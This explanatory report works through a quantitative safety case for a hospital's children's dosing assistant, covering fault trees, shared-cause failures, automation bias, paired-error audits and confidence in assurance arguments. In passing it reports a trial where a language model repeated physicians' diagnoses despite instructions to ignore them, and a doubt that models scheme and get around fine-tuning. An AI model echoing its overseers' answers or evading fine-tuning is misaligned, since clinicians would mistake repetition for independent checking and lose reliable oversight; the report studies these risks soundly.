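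The safeguard proposed by Hagiwara and colleagues shows how hard it is to correct one hazard without creating another. The system would warn the clinician when two methods of explaining its diagnosis disagree. In a test on 40 images of skin lesions, they compared which areas of each image two such methods marked as important. The overlap averaged 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they treat anything up to 0.4 as low, so the great majority of images would trigger a warning. Their example of a suspicious case, an unusual mole that the system wrongly appears sure about, has an overlap of 0.363, which is far above the average. Clinicians would soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on almost every image, as one Therac-25 operator did with error messages. Warnings would be rarer if the system compared medical concepts instead of image areas, because agreement on concepts averaged 0.70.

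### What to enter for event R

R is the probability that the clinician approves a harmful draft that has got past the checker. An analyst who treated the review as an ordinary diagnosis in SPAR-H would start with R at 0.01. In the studies of wrong advice, people made errors in about 25 to 80 per cent of cases. R appears in all six minimal cut sets, so changing it from 0.01 to 0.3 makes the top event 30 times as likely.

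None of those studies involved children's doses, and a tenfold overdose may be easier to spot than a wrong mammogram rating, so the hospital needs its own measurement. Suppose 60 clinicians each review 50 drafts, one of which contains a planted harmful dose, and 18 of the clinicians approve that draft. The estimate for R is then 30 per cent, with an upper limit of about 41 per cent. A sample of 60 people is enough to show that this error is common, although it would be far too small to prove that an error is rare.

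Even this result may be too optimistic. One draft in 50 is harmful in the study, compared with fewer than one in 500 on the ward if the model meets its target, and people search less carefully for something they rarely find. The hospital could occasionally plant a harmful draft in live work and use software to block it after approval. But the fault tree would have to include that software, because a planted dose could reach a child if the software failed.

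The planted errors also have to cover the different causes of a harmful draft. If the model miscalculates (M), the correct weight is on the screen and the clinician can redo the calculation. If the nurse has typed 41 kg instead of 14 (U), the dose matches the weight on the screen, and the clinician will notice the error only if the child's age or size looks wrong for that weight. A study that plants only miscalculations would greatly underestimate R for the cut sets containing U. The hospital would do better to estimate R separately for each cause.

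A clinician who rejected every draft would reduce R to zero, so the hospital also has to count how often clinicians reject correct drafts. Suppose 2 of every 1,000 drafts that reach the clinicians are harmful, and a campaign against automation bias lowers R from 0.3 to 0.1. That prevents 0.4 harmful doses per 1,000 drafts. But if the clinicians also begin to reject 10 per cent of the correct drafts, and make a harmful error in one of every 100 doses they write by hand instead, they add about one harmful dose per 1,000 drafts. If the fault tree's top event includes only doses that began as drafts, its estimate of harm falls even though the children receive more harmful doses overall.

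*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. This should reduce both problems, because the clinician has to explain a disagreement instead of just accepting or dismissing a draft. But it also takes up most of the time the assistant was supposed to save, so the hospital might require it only for drugs with a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a dangerous one.

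## When may the probabilities be multiplied?

Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Only then can an analyst multiply their separate probabilities. In all other cases, the second figure has to be the probability of the second event given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The hospital measured its six basic events separately. It knows how often clinicians miss a harmful draft, but a fault tree requires the rate at which they miss harmful drafts that the checker has already missed.

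### The hospital's calculation

All the figures below are invented. M is the upper limit from the clean test of 1,500 cases. U and R are lower than in the first counts because the hospital has since redesigned the weight screen and the review page.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| M: the model writes a harmful dose from correct data | 0.002 |
| I: the data feed drops part of the record | 0.0005 |
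| U: the nurse types a wrong weight | 0.001 |
| C: the checker is running but misses the error | 0.1 |
| O: the checker is off or out of date | 0.02 |
| R: the clinician misses the error | 0.2 |

Assume for now that all six are independent. The draft contains a harmful dose with probability

1 − (0.998 × 0.9995 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0035

The checker fails if it is off, or if it is on and misses the error:

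0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118

The top event needs a harmful draft, a failed checker and a clinician who misses the error:

0.0035 × 0.118 × 0.2 ≈ 0.000083

That is one harmful dose in about 12,000 drafts, or slightly less than one a year if the hospital produces 10,000 drafts a year.

But the checker calculates its limits from the weight that the nurse typed, so it approves a dose that suits a wrong weight, such as 41 kg for a child of 14 kg. After a wrong weight, the probability that the checker fails is therefore 1 instead of 0.118, and only the clinician is left. The hospital has to calculate the two branches separately:

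- Model or data feed: 0.0025 × 0.118 × 0.2 = 0.000059
- Wrong weight: 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002
- Total: about 0.00026

The risk is three times the first estimate, although none of the six figures has changed. In the tree, {U, R} replaces the two longer cut sets that contained U. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same treatment for digital control systems in nuclear plants. When several components depend on one system, the analyst should include that dependence in the logic model.

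The correction also changes what the hospital should fix. A flawless model would reduce the risk by 0.002 × 0.118 × 0.2 = 0.000047, which is 57 per cent of the first total but only 18 per cent of the second. A hospital that trusted the first calculation might buy a better model and leave most of the risk in place.

Clinicians may also check less carefully because the draft comes from a machine, as the physicians who received wrong advice in the Pakistani trial probably did. If automation bias raises R from 0.2 to 0.35, both branches grow in proportion:

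0.00026 × 0.35 / 0.2 ≈ 0.00045

This is one harmful dose in about 2,200 drafts, more than five times the first result.

Some dependences hardly change the total. For example, when the checker is off, the missing warning misleads clinicians. If this raises R from 0.2 to 0.5 on those occasions, the total rises only from 0.00026 to about 0.00028, because the checker is rarely off. A calculation like this is worth doing before paying for a study of the dependence.

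### Factors for equipment and for people

Often the analyst suspects a shared cause but can't draw it as a separate event. For equipment, the simplest method is the beta factor. The analyst assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from a shared cause and, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, that this cause disables every part in the group at once. For two parts that each fail with probability Q, the probability that both fail is about

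βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The fuel tank had two alarms that each failed on 2 in 100 occasions. With β = 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.002 from the shared cause plus 0.0003 from independent failures. The total, 0.0023, is nearly six times the 0.0004 that results from assuming independence. Because most of it comes from the shared cause, making each alarm a little more reliable on its own would barely reduce it.

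By the same formula, a second copy of the checker would be a poor investment, because it would reduce the probability of failure only from 0.118 to about 0.109. Two copies of one program miss exactly the same errors, so β is 1 for event C. For event O, staff who forget to update one copy may well forget the other. With β = 0.5 for event O, both copies are off or out of date with probability 0.0101, and the pair fails with probability 0.0101 + 0.9899 × 0.1 ≈ 0.109. If the copies failed independently, the probability would be 0.118², or about 0.014.

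Nuclear analysts estimate such factors from failure records. Using US plant data for 2006 to 2020, Ma and colleagues estimated that about 1.07 per cent of pump failures in one category disabled both pumps in a pair. If the pumps failed independently, each once in 1,000 attempts (an invented rate), the share would be about 0.05 per cent, roughly a twentieth of the observed one. Recorded common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which makes the factors harder to estimate. Hospitals that use language models have no comparable database.

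For people, THERP (the method with the tables of human error rates) has five levels of dependence. Let k be the probability of the second error when nothing connects it to the first. At moderate dependence, with k = 0.2, the probability of the second error after the first is

(1 + 6 × 0.2) / 7 ≈ 0.31

In the table, each level applies to the clinician's review after a nurse types a wrong weight. R stays at 0.2 in the other branch.

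| Dependence | Formula | R after a wrong weight | Top event, per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.20 | 0.00026 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.24 | 0.00030 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.31 | 0.00037 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.60 | 0.00066 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00106 |

Analysts choose the level of dependence based on how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. The nurse and the clinician are different people who work at different times, which suggests a low level, but the level may be high because the wrong dose fits the weight on the clinician's screen. Choosing high instead of low more than doubles the result.

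The level of dependence matters even more when the second error is rare. With k = 0.001, the low-dependence formula gives 0.051, about fifty times k. It never gives less than 5 per cent, so the answer depends almost entirely on the analyst's choice of level rather than the measured error rate.

According to *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026), the percentages behind the levels never had a documented basis. The original handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park calculated the dependence between pairs of actions by student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs, it ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for THERP's low level and 14 per cent for its moderate level.

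These results are probably too high. Both actions failed in only one or two trials per pair. Yang and Park also set the students' ordinary error rate at 0.1 per cent, although the students failed the earlier action in 6 to 33 per cent of trials. A baseline that is too low makes ordinary errors look like dependence. They call the analysis preliminary. With a newer model from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, analysts work out how the first failure changes the situation in which the next person acts. For the hospital, that change would be the wrong number on the clinician's screen.

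### Why separate designs fail on the same inputs

Two barriers can fail together even if they share no parts or data and the people involved don't influence each other. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

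Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran every version on one million random test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

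Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99 per cent of tests. However, two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two tests.

The programmers had made similar mistakes. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Because of this fault, one version failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those tests. If the failures had been independent, we would expect both versions to fail together in about 0.009 of the million tests. A common background doesn't explain the similar mistakes, since all the shared faults that Knight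 and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of the common mistakes.

A shared misconception doesn't always cause failures on the same cases, though. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. Their versions each failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but two or more failed on the same test only eight times.

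In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single version failed about 700 times in a million tests on average, and a pair chosen at random failed together about 13 times. That is a large improvement, but independence would have predicted less than one joint failure. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that separate versions are useless, and they warned that the result may not extend to other programs. Theirs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

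Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why such coincidences should be expected: some inputs are harder than others, for everyone. The hospital's patients can illustrate this. Say that 10 per cent of cases are rare ones, such as very premature babies, and that the error rates are as follows:

| | Routine cases (90%) | Rare cases (10%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a harmful dose | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19% |
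| A clinician misses a harmful dose | 15% | 65% | 20% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0019 × 0.2 = 0.00038. The correct calculation multiplies within each group and then adds:

0.9 × 0.001 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.65 ≈ 0.00079

The result is twice as high, even though the model and the clinician err independently within each group. More than half of the model's harmful doses are for the rare cases, where clinicians are least likely to notice them. If the hospital plants its test errors evenly across all patients, it will measure R as 0.2, but R is 0.41 for the harmful doses the model writes. The planted errors should therefore follow the model's pattern of mistakes.

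### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that would measure this overlap directly, before a hospital starts to use a model. Clinicians diagnose a set of the hospital's own cases without help. A fixed version of the model diagnoses the same cases from the same information. Evaluators then score both against a standard that they set in advance, and put each case in one of four classes. The percentages come from an invented example in their paper:

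| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | Shared success: 84.5% | Model-only error: 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | Clinician-only error: 8.0% | Shared error: 1.5% |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases and the model in 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases (0.095 × 0.075). In the audit, both are wrong in 1.5 per cent, about twice as many. Clinicians err in 20 per cent of the cases that the model gets wrong, compared with 9.5 per cent overall.

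Two equally accurate models can differ in how many of the clinicians' errors they catch. Suppose the clinicians and both models are each right 90 per cent of the time. One model could fail on exactly the cases the clinicians get wrong and catch none of their errors, while the other could fail only on cases the clinicians get right and catch all of them.

Sample size is the main difficulty. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence. A clinician and a model pass only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. At the example's error rates, a pair whose errors really are independent would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, because about seven shared errors are expected and passing requires no more than about two. With 20,000 cases, an independent pair would pass 60 per cent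 of the time, but grading that many cases at five minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year for one person.

But I don't think a hospital needs to prove independence. A fault tree needs the probability that both fail, and the audit measures that directly. In the example, the 95 per cent interval for shared errors runs from 0.9 to 2.5 per cent, and the hospital could enter 2.5 per cent. The small sample would make that figure pessimistic, but the hospital would not have to assume anything about how the errors are related.

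As with tests of a single model, direct measurement becomes impractical when the probability is extremely small. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires.

Amoei and colleagues have not carried out their audit. To their knowledge, no one has yet published the four-class breakdown for unaided clinicians and a fixed model on a hospital's own cases. They also say the hospital should repeat the audit with clinicians who can see the model's answers, because the overlap may grow once the clinicians and the model interact.

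### Models that repeat the clinician's answer

The clinician can also influence the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working alongside a clinician. In one group, the model analysed each case first. In the other, physicians worked out their own answers first, then pasted them into the system with the case.

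Afterwards, the researchers took 29 cases from each group and checked whether the model's list of possible diagnoses contained all three of the physician's. It did in 3 per cent of cases when the model answered first and in 48 per cent when it answered second. For recommended next steps, the figures were 24 and 52 per cent. The model was sometimes influenced by the physician's answer even when instructed to disregard it. A hospital that uses a model as a second opinion can therefore mistake a repetition of the physician's answer for independent confirmation.

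The comparison is small, and the researchers decided on it only after the trial. It also counts repeated diagnoses, many of which may have been correct, so it doesn't show how often the model repeated an error.

The trial also produced an argument for letting the model go first. Physicians who saw its analysis before answering scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 16). The model scored at least as well alone as the physicians did with its help, so it was usually right, and following advice that is usually right raises the average score. But nobody planted errors in the advice, so the trial can't show how much harm the same order would do when the model is wrong, which is mostly what a safety case is about.

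### Making the barriers less dependent

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to keep failures independent. In the hospital, the weight is the obvious place to start looking.

The checker could compare the typed weight with the normal range for the age in the child's hospital record. If this catches 80 per cent of harmful weight errors, the wrong-weight branch falls from 0.0002 to 0.00004 and the total from 0.00026 to about 0.0001. This 62 per cent reduction is more than three times what a flawless model would achieve. Small errors would still get through, because 14 kg and 17 kg are both normal weights for a three-year-old. An electronic scale that sends the weight straight to the software would prevent typing errors, but the assistant, the checker and the clinician would then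 all depend on the scale, so the comparison with age would still be useful.

If having clinicians decide on a dose before they see the draft brings R back from 0.35 to 0.2, the total falls from 0.00045 to 0.00026. Deciding first doesn't correct an error in the shared weight. A clinician who calculates from 41 kg will arrive at the same wrong dose as the assistant, and their agreement will look reassuring. The clinician therefore also needs other information, such as the weight at the last visit or a look at the child. When the model gives the second opinion, the software should withhold the clinician's answer until the model has finished, because an instruction to ignore it may not work. If the two disagree, Amoei and colleagues recommend asking an uninvolved second clinician.

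A different kind of check usually helps more than another copy of the same one. Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. A hospital might likewise ask a second language model to check the first. But a study by Zöller and colleagues, cited by Amoei and colleagues, compared physicians and models on 2,133 written cases and found that two models' errors were more alike than a model's and a physician's. A pharmacist, or a program with fixed dose limits, is therefore likely to catch more of the first model's errors than an equally accurate second model would. Even very different checkers find some of the same cases hard. In breast screening, for example, lesions that are difficult for radiologists to diagnose are also difficult for AI.

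The overlap can also change when the developer updates the model. Suppose a new version is wrong in 5 per cent of the audit's cases instead of 7.5, but the model and the clinicians are both wrong in 3 per cent instead of 1.5. The new version is more accurate, yet patients would face twice as many errors that neither the clinician nor the model catches. Amoei and colleagues therefore want a new audit after every significant update, which will be hardest for hospitals whose suppliers update their models often.

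## How do the separate results become one argument for acceptance?

The hospital has a probability for each basic event and a fault tree that combines them. To decide whether to use the assistant, it also needs a limit on the risk it will accept, reasons to believe the figures and a statement of where they apply. The safety case puts all of this into one argument. The limit and every figure about the hospital are invented.

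### The hospital's safety case in words

The top claim is that fewer than 1 in 10,000 drafts leads to a harmful dose reaching a child. It covers one version of the model, the children's wards of this hospital, staff who have completed the training, and drugs for which the checker has limits. Several claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete | Records of the FMEA, HAZOP and STPA; a search of incident reports; an outside reviewer's attempt to add to the list |
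| Model: at most 2 harmful doses per 1,000 drafts from correct data | 1,500 clean test cases; the grader's results on planted errors |
| Data feed: at most 5 incomplete records per 10,000 drafts | A comparison of hospital records with what reached the model |
| Typed weight: at most 1 harmful error per 1,000 drafts | A second weighing of a sample of children |
| Late correction: the assistant never uses a weight that the nurse has since changed | Tests of the function that discards the old draft |
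| Checker: off or out of date for at most 2% of drafts, and otherwise misses at most 10% of harmful ones | Configuration logs; a test with planted errors |
| Clinicians miss at most 20% of the harmful drafts they see | A review study with planted errors |
| The figures fit this hospital | Counts of patients by type; a comparison of test cases with real drafts; a record of software versions |
| Together, the claims above keep the total below 1 in 10,000 | The fault tree, with a list of known dependences |

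"At most" means a 95 per cent upper limit, and some of these limits take far more work to support than others. By the 3/n rule, the claim about the data feed requires 6,000 comparisons without a fault, which a program can make overnight. The claim about weights requires 3,000 second weighings without a harmful error, which could take nurses months.

The last row uses the fault tree as evidence for the step from the separate claims to the total. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) uses an example argument in which a fault tree sits lower down and supports the claim that one hazard's probability is below one in a million. The hospital's tree has to cover all the hazards because the limit applies to their sum. Three hazards that each stayed just below 0.0001 could add up to almost 0.0003.

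### Does the design meet the limit?

If the six basic events were independent, the total would be 0.000083 and the assistant would pass. But the checker relies on the weight the nurse typed, which raises the total to 0.00026. This makes the top claim false, even though every claim about a single event is still true. If clinicians also check less carefully because they see the draft first, the total rises to 0.00045.

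The hospital can compare design changes before paying for any of them. The last row of the table shows the effect of an electronic scale, assuming it cuts harmful weight errors from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000.

| Design | Clinician sees the draft first | Clinician decides on a dose first |
|---|---|---|
| Current design | 0.00045 | 0.00026 |
| Current design with a flawless model | 0.00037 | 0.00021 |
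| Checker compares the weight with the child's age | 0.00017 | 0.000099 |
| Age comparison and electronic scale | 0.00012 | 0.000067 |

Only two designs pass. Both include the age comparison and have the clinician decide first. The design without the scale would fail if clinicians missed 21 per cent of harmful drafts instead of 20.

Each change also adds a claim to the safety case. The hospital would have to show that the age comparison catches at least 80 per cent of harmful weight errors, and that clinicians decide on a dose before seeing the draft. The software could enforce that order by hiding the draft until the clinician has entered a dose.

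### Four acceptance criteria

A fixed limit is easy to check, and the hospital can set it before anyone knows the result. But it leaves out what happens if the hospital rejects the assistant. Suppose, as before, that clinicians make a harmful error in one of every 100 doses they write by hand. Even the current design, with a harmful-dose rate of 0.00045, would reduce harmful doses from 100 to about 5 per 10,000. If the hospital rejected it for exceeding the limit, clinicians would keep writing doses by hand, which is much more dangerous.

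The current design would meet a criterion of "no worse than current practice". *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) lists "no less reliable than the old" among the claims that engineers can make with limited evidence. The hospital would have to measure the old practice in the same terms, which is fairly easy when errors are common. For example, 10 harmful doses among 1,000 handwritten ones give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. But an assistant that is no worse on average can still be worse for some group of patients, and a design that improves on a poor practice may still have flaws that could easily be fixed.

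Those flaws matter under the third criterion, which comes from British safety law and requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With clinicians deciding first and 10,000 drafts a year, the age comparison would prevent about 1.6 harmful doses a year for perhaps a few days of programming, so the hospital would have to add it even if the other criteria could be met without it. Putting new scales on every ward would then prevent only about one more harmful dose every three years, and whether that justifies the cost is a matter of judgement. On its own, ALARP could leave a high risk in place because reducing it is expensive, so British regulators generally combine it with an upper limit on risk.

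A hospital can also weigh the risk against the benefits. If the assistant saved two minutes per draft, clinicians would gain about 330 hours a year, although having them decide first would use up most of that. Somebody has to judge how many hours are worth one harmful dose, given that children bear the risk while clinicians save the time. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) has a chapter on risk-benefit arguments, including how to tell whether a system needs one.

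### How sure is the hospital of the total?

If each of the six probabilities is a 95 per cent upper limit, each has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low. In the worst case, no two are too low at the same time, so the chance that at least one is too low is 30 per cent, and the hospital can guarantee only 70 per cent confidence that all six limits hold. If the errors are independent, that confidence is still only 0.95^6, or about 74 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent confidence in all six, the hospital would need about 99.2 per cent confidence in each, and the model would need nearly 2,400 clean cases instead of 1,500 to support the same limit.

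The 70 per cent is a minimum. Most of the true probabilities are probably well below their limits, so the total could be acceptable even if one limit is slightly wrong. But none of the six limits covers a branch missing from the tree. Before anyone thought of the late correction, all six limits could have been right while the total was still too low.

The probability of harm is therefore separate from the confidence that the argument for it is correct. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and turns out to be right 19 times out of 20. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that combines the two:

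R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Take the best design, with R₁ = 0.000067, and suppose that the risk would be 0.001 if the argument were wrong. With 90 per cent confidence, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0.000067 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00016

This is above the limit, and more than half of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The hospital would need to be about 96.5 per cent confident in the argument to meet the limit.

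### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues looked for a way to obtain such a confidence figure. They applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases, to part of an argument that an AI model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

The method has three stages. In the first, the developer builds a positive case, in which every step from evidence to claim must be logically complete. In the cyber argument, for example, the developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims support this: detection takes at most one day, revising the safety case at most five, and shutting down the model at most one. These guarantee the seven-day limit only if there is no delay between the steps, so the developer must state that condition as a separate claim, called a side-claim,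 so that reviewers can challenge it.

Developers and reviewers then look for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, which could take the following forms in the hospital:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | An audit of real drafts finds 4 harmful doses per 1,000, twice the claimed maximum |
| Undermining | The quality of the evidence | Only volunteers took part in the review study, and they may be unusually careful |
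| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The study planted errors evenly across all patients, but the model's errors are mostly in drafts for very premature babies, where clinicians miss more |

If a defeater stands, the claim loses its support, and so does every claim above it. In the undercutting example, clinicians would miss 41 per cent of the model's harmful doses instead of 20 per cent. Even the best design would then have a total of about 0.00012 and exceed the limit. The hospital could exclude very premature babies from the scope, which would bring the total for the remaining children back under the limit.

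In the last stage, the developer lists the remaining doubts and decides whether the resulting risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues found this difficult for previously unseen kinds of cyberattack, because it is hard to estimate the risk of failing to detect something unknown.

Language models played a panel of experts to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters, or doubts about the cyber argument, was justified. The estimates ranged from 62 to 73 per cent for seven of the doubts, and the estimate was 19 per cent for the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar figures, but a panel of language models could easily make the same mistake in every run.

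Barrett and colleagues then carried confidence upwards through the seven-day argument, starting from illustrative values of 60, 90 and 80 per cent for the three supporting claims. They used two rules. One multiplies the confidence in all the parts. The other adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence, and is the same calculation that gave the hospital 70 per cent. Including the side-claims, multiplication gave 20 per cent and adding the doubts gave zero. To reach 95 per cent overall, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3 per cent:

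0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

A full safety case has many more parts, and multiplying 50 parts at 99.3 per cent each gives only about 70 per cent. The rules therefore penalise thorough authors, because only the assumptions they write down lower the result.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these rules for general use, but consider them right for the seven-day argument, where every step has to be on time. In their newer method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several supports. If the supports deal with separate hazards, the assessor averages the confidence in each, weighted by its hazard's share of the risk. If the supports are different checks of the same thing, the assessor multiplies the doubts.

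For example, an engineer who is 95 per cent confident in a result because of testing and 90 per cent confident because of a separate analysis of the code has doubts of 5 and 10 per cent. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by the confidence that the two checks are independent. If that is 90 per cent, the result is about 89.5 per cent, which is lower than for testing alone. A second check shouldn't make anyone less confident in the first, even if it turns out to be redundant. The error is on the cautious side, but it could lead a hospital to leave out a useful check.

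### Counterexamples to confidence scores

Graydon and Holloway, researchers at NASA, examined 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They found examples of implausible results for nine of the methods.

Some methods let strong evidence for most hazards hide weak evidence for one. In a method by Ayoub and colleagues, an argument covering 21 hazards scored 0.80 for how well the evidence supported the safety claim. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, the score fell only to 0.77. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.08. In another method, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89 to 86 per cent.

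Another method rates a hazard log by asking questions such as whether a different person verified it and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long record of incompetence who check each other's work. Every answer could be favourable, because a record of incompetence is also information on competence, and the log would then receive a very high rating.

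Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument logically sound. If the evidence for one hazard were worthless, they would reject the argument before calculating anything. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so a worthless list would reduce the result to almost zero.

This deals with the extreme cases, but moderate weaknesses remain a problem. If an assessor has 95 per cent confidence in one claim and 50 per cent in another, the plain average is 72.5 per cent. Splitting the first claim into ten, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because hazards usually divide naturally and each smaller claim would have weaker evidence. But a hospital could reasonably count wrong weights as one hazard or as three (slips, wrong units and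 old weights), and the same audit could support all three.

Graydon and Holloway also want controlled experiments or historical studies showing that typical assessors get trustworthy results. Only two of the 12 methods had been tested on people, one with 31 students and the other in a survey of 21 experts. Bloomfield and Rushby defend their method with derivations and worked examples, which don't meet that demand. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and one positively.

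The hospital can still use the numbers to compare doubts and decide which to investigate first, which is mainly how Bloomfield and Rushby intend them to be used. For approval, it is better off listing the remaining doubts in words beside the calculated risk than relying on a precise-looking figure such as 96.5 per cent. The FDA has a separate confidence argument for setting out such doubts.

### The BIG argument

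The hospital buys its model from a developer, who may already have written a safety case for it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure that would connect that case to the hospital's own. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means weighing safety openly against other values, such as fairness and human autonomy. "Integrated" means connecting technical claims to clinical and social ones. "Grounded" means that AI-specific evidence, such as a test score, has to relate to established safety practice, beginning with hazards.

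One example of integration is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical risk is that it recommends a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developer can penalise the model for such recommendations during training. The clinical claim and the training objective then depend on each other, and a reader should be able to trace one to the other.

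The structure has four connected arguments, and the hospital's material could fit into them like this:

| Argument | What would go there in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Whether newborns bear more risk than older children, and who agreed to that |
| System safety | The fault tree, the checker, the clinician's review and the late-correction function |
| AI model for a specific purpose | The 1,500 dosing cases |
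| General-purpose AI model | The developer's own evaluations, outside audits and attempts to break the model's safeguards |

Habli and colleagues say that safety cases for the most advanced models have concentrated almost entirely on dangerous capabilities, such as help with bioweapons, and have neglected the more immediate risks of putting a model into a product. A developer's evidence that the model won't help anyone make a weapon doesn't support any of the hospital's claims about doses. The structure of the argument makes that gap easy to see, but the hospital still needs to run its own tests to fill it.

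### Which claims does a change reopen?

The safety case is valid for particular versions, users and wards, so the hospital needs to know which claims to check again after a change:

| Change | Claims to check again |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Model errors; the miss rates of the checker and the clinicians; the list of dependences |
| Use in the neonatal unit | Model errors; typed weights; the checker's limits; the clinicians' miss rate; the fit of the figures |
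| Temporary nurses from an agency | Typed weights |
| A new drug | Model errors; the checker's limits |
| New software for the hospital record | The data feed; the list of hazards |

After a model update, the hospital needs to re-examine the claims about the checker and the clinicians because it tested both with planted errors that resembled the old version's mistakes. The new version might make fewer tenfold errors, which are easy to catch, and more errors that look plausible. The claims about typed weights and about how often the checker is off can stay as they are.

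The fault tree also shows how much a new version of the model may differ. In the best design, the model's error rate could rise from 0.002 to about 0.0034 before the total reached the limit, if the other figures hold. About 900 cases without an error would support that higher rate, so the hospital could run a shorter test first and begin with the checker and the clinicians. The hospital can do this only if it knows the model has changed, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates.

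Software can do some of this tracking. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Xiaofei Zhao, 2026) proposes storing every safety result as a machine-readable record with six parts: the property, a description, the measure, the value, the evidence and the conditions under which it holds. The record also contains a digital fingerprint of the exact file that the developer tested. If the file changes, its fingerprint no longer matches, and the software rechecks only the records that depend on that file. Rules then combine the records, and a program blocks a release if the combined result breaks a stated policy.

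Zhao's worked example is a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The old collection has 8,000 documents and an accuracy of 0.95, and a developer adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. The rule takes the weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

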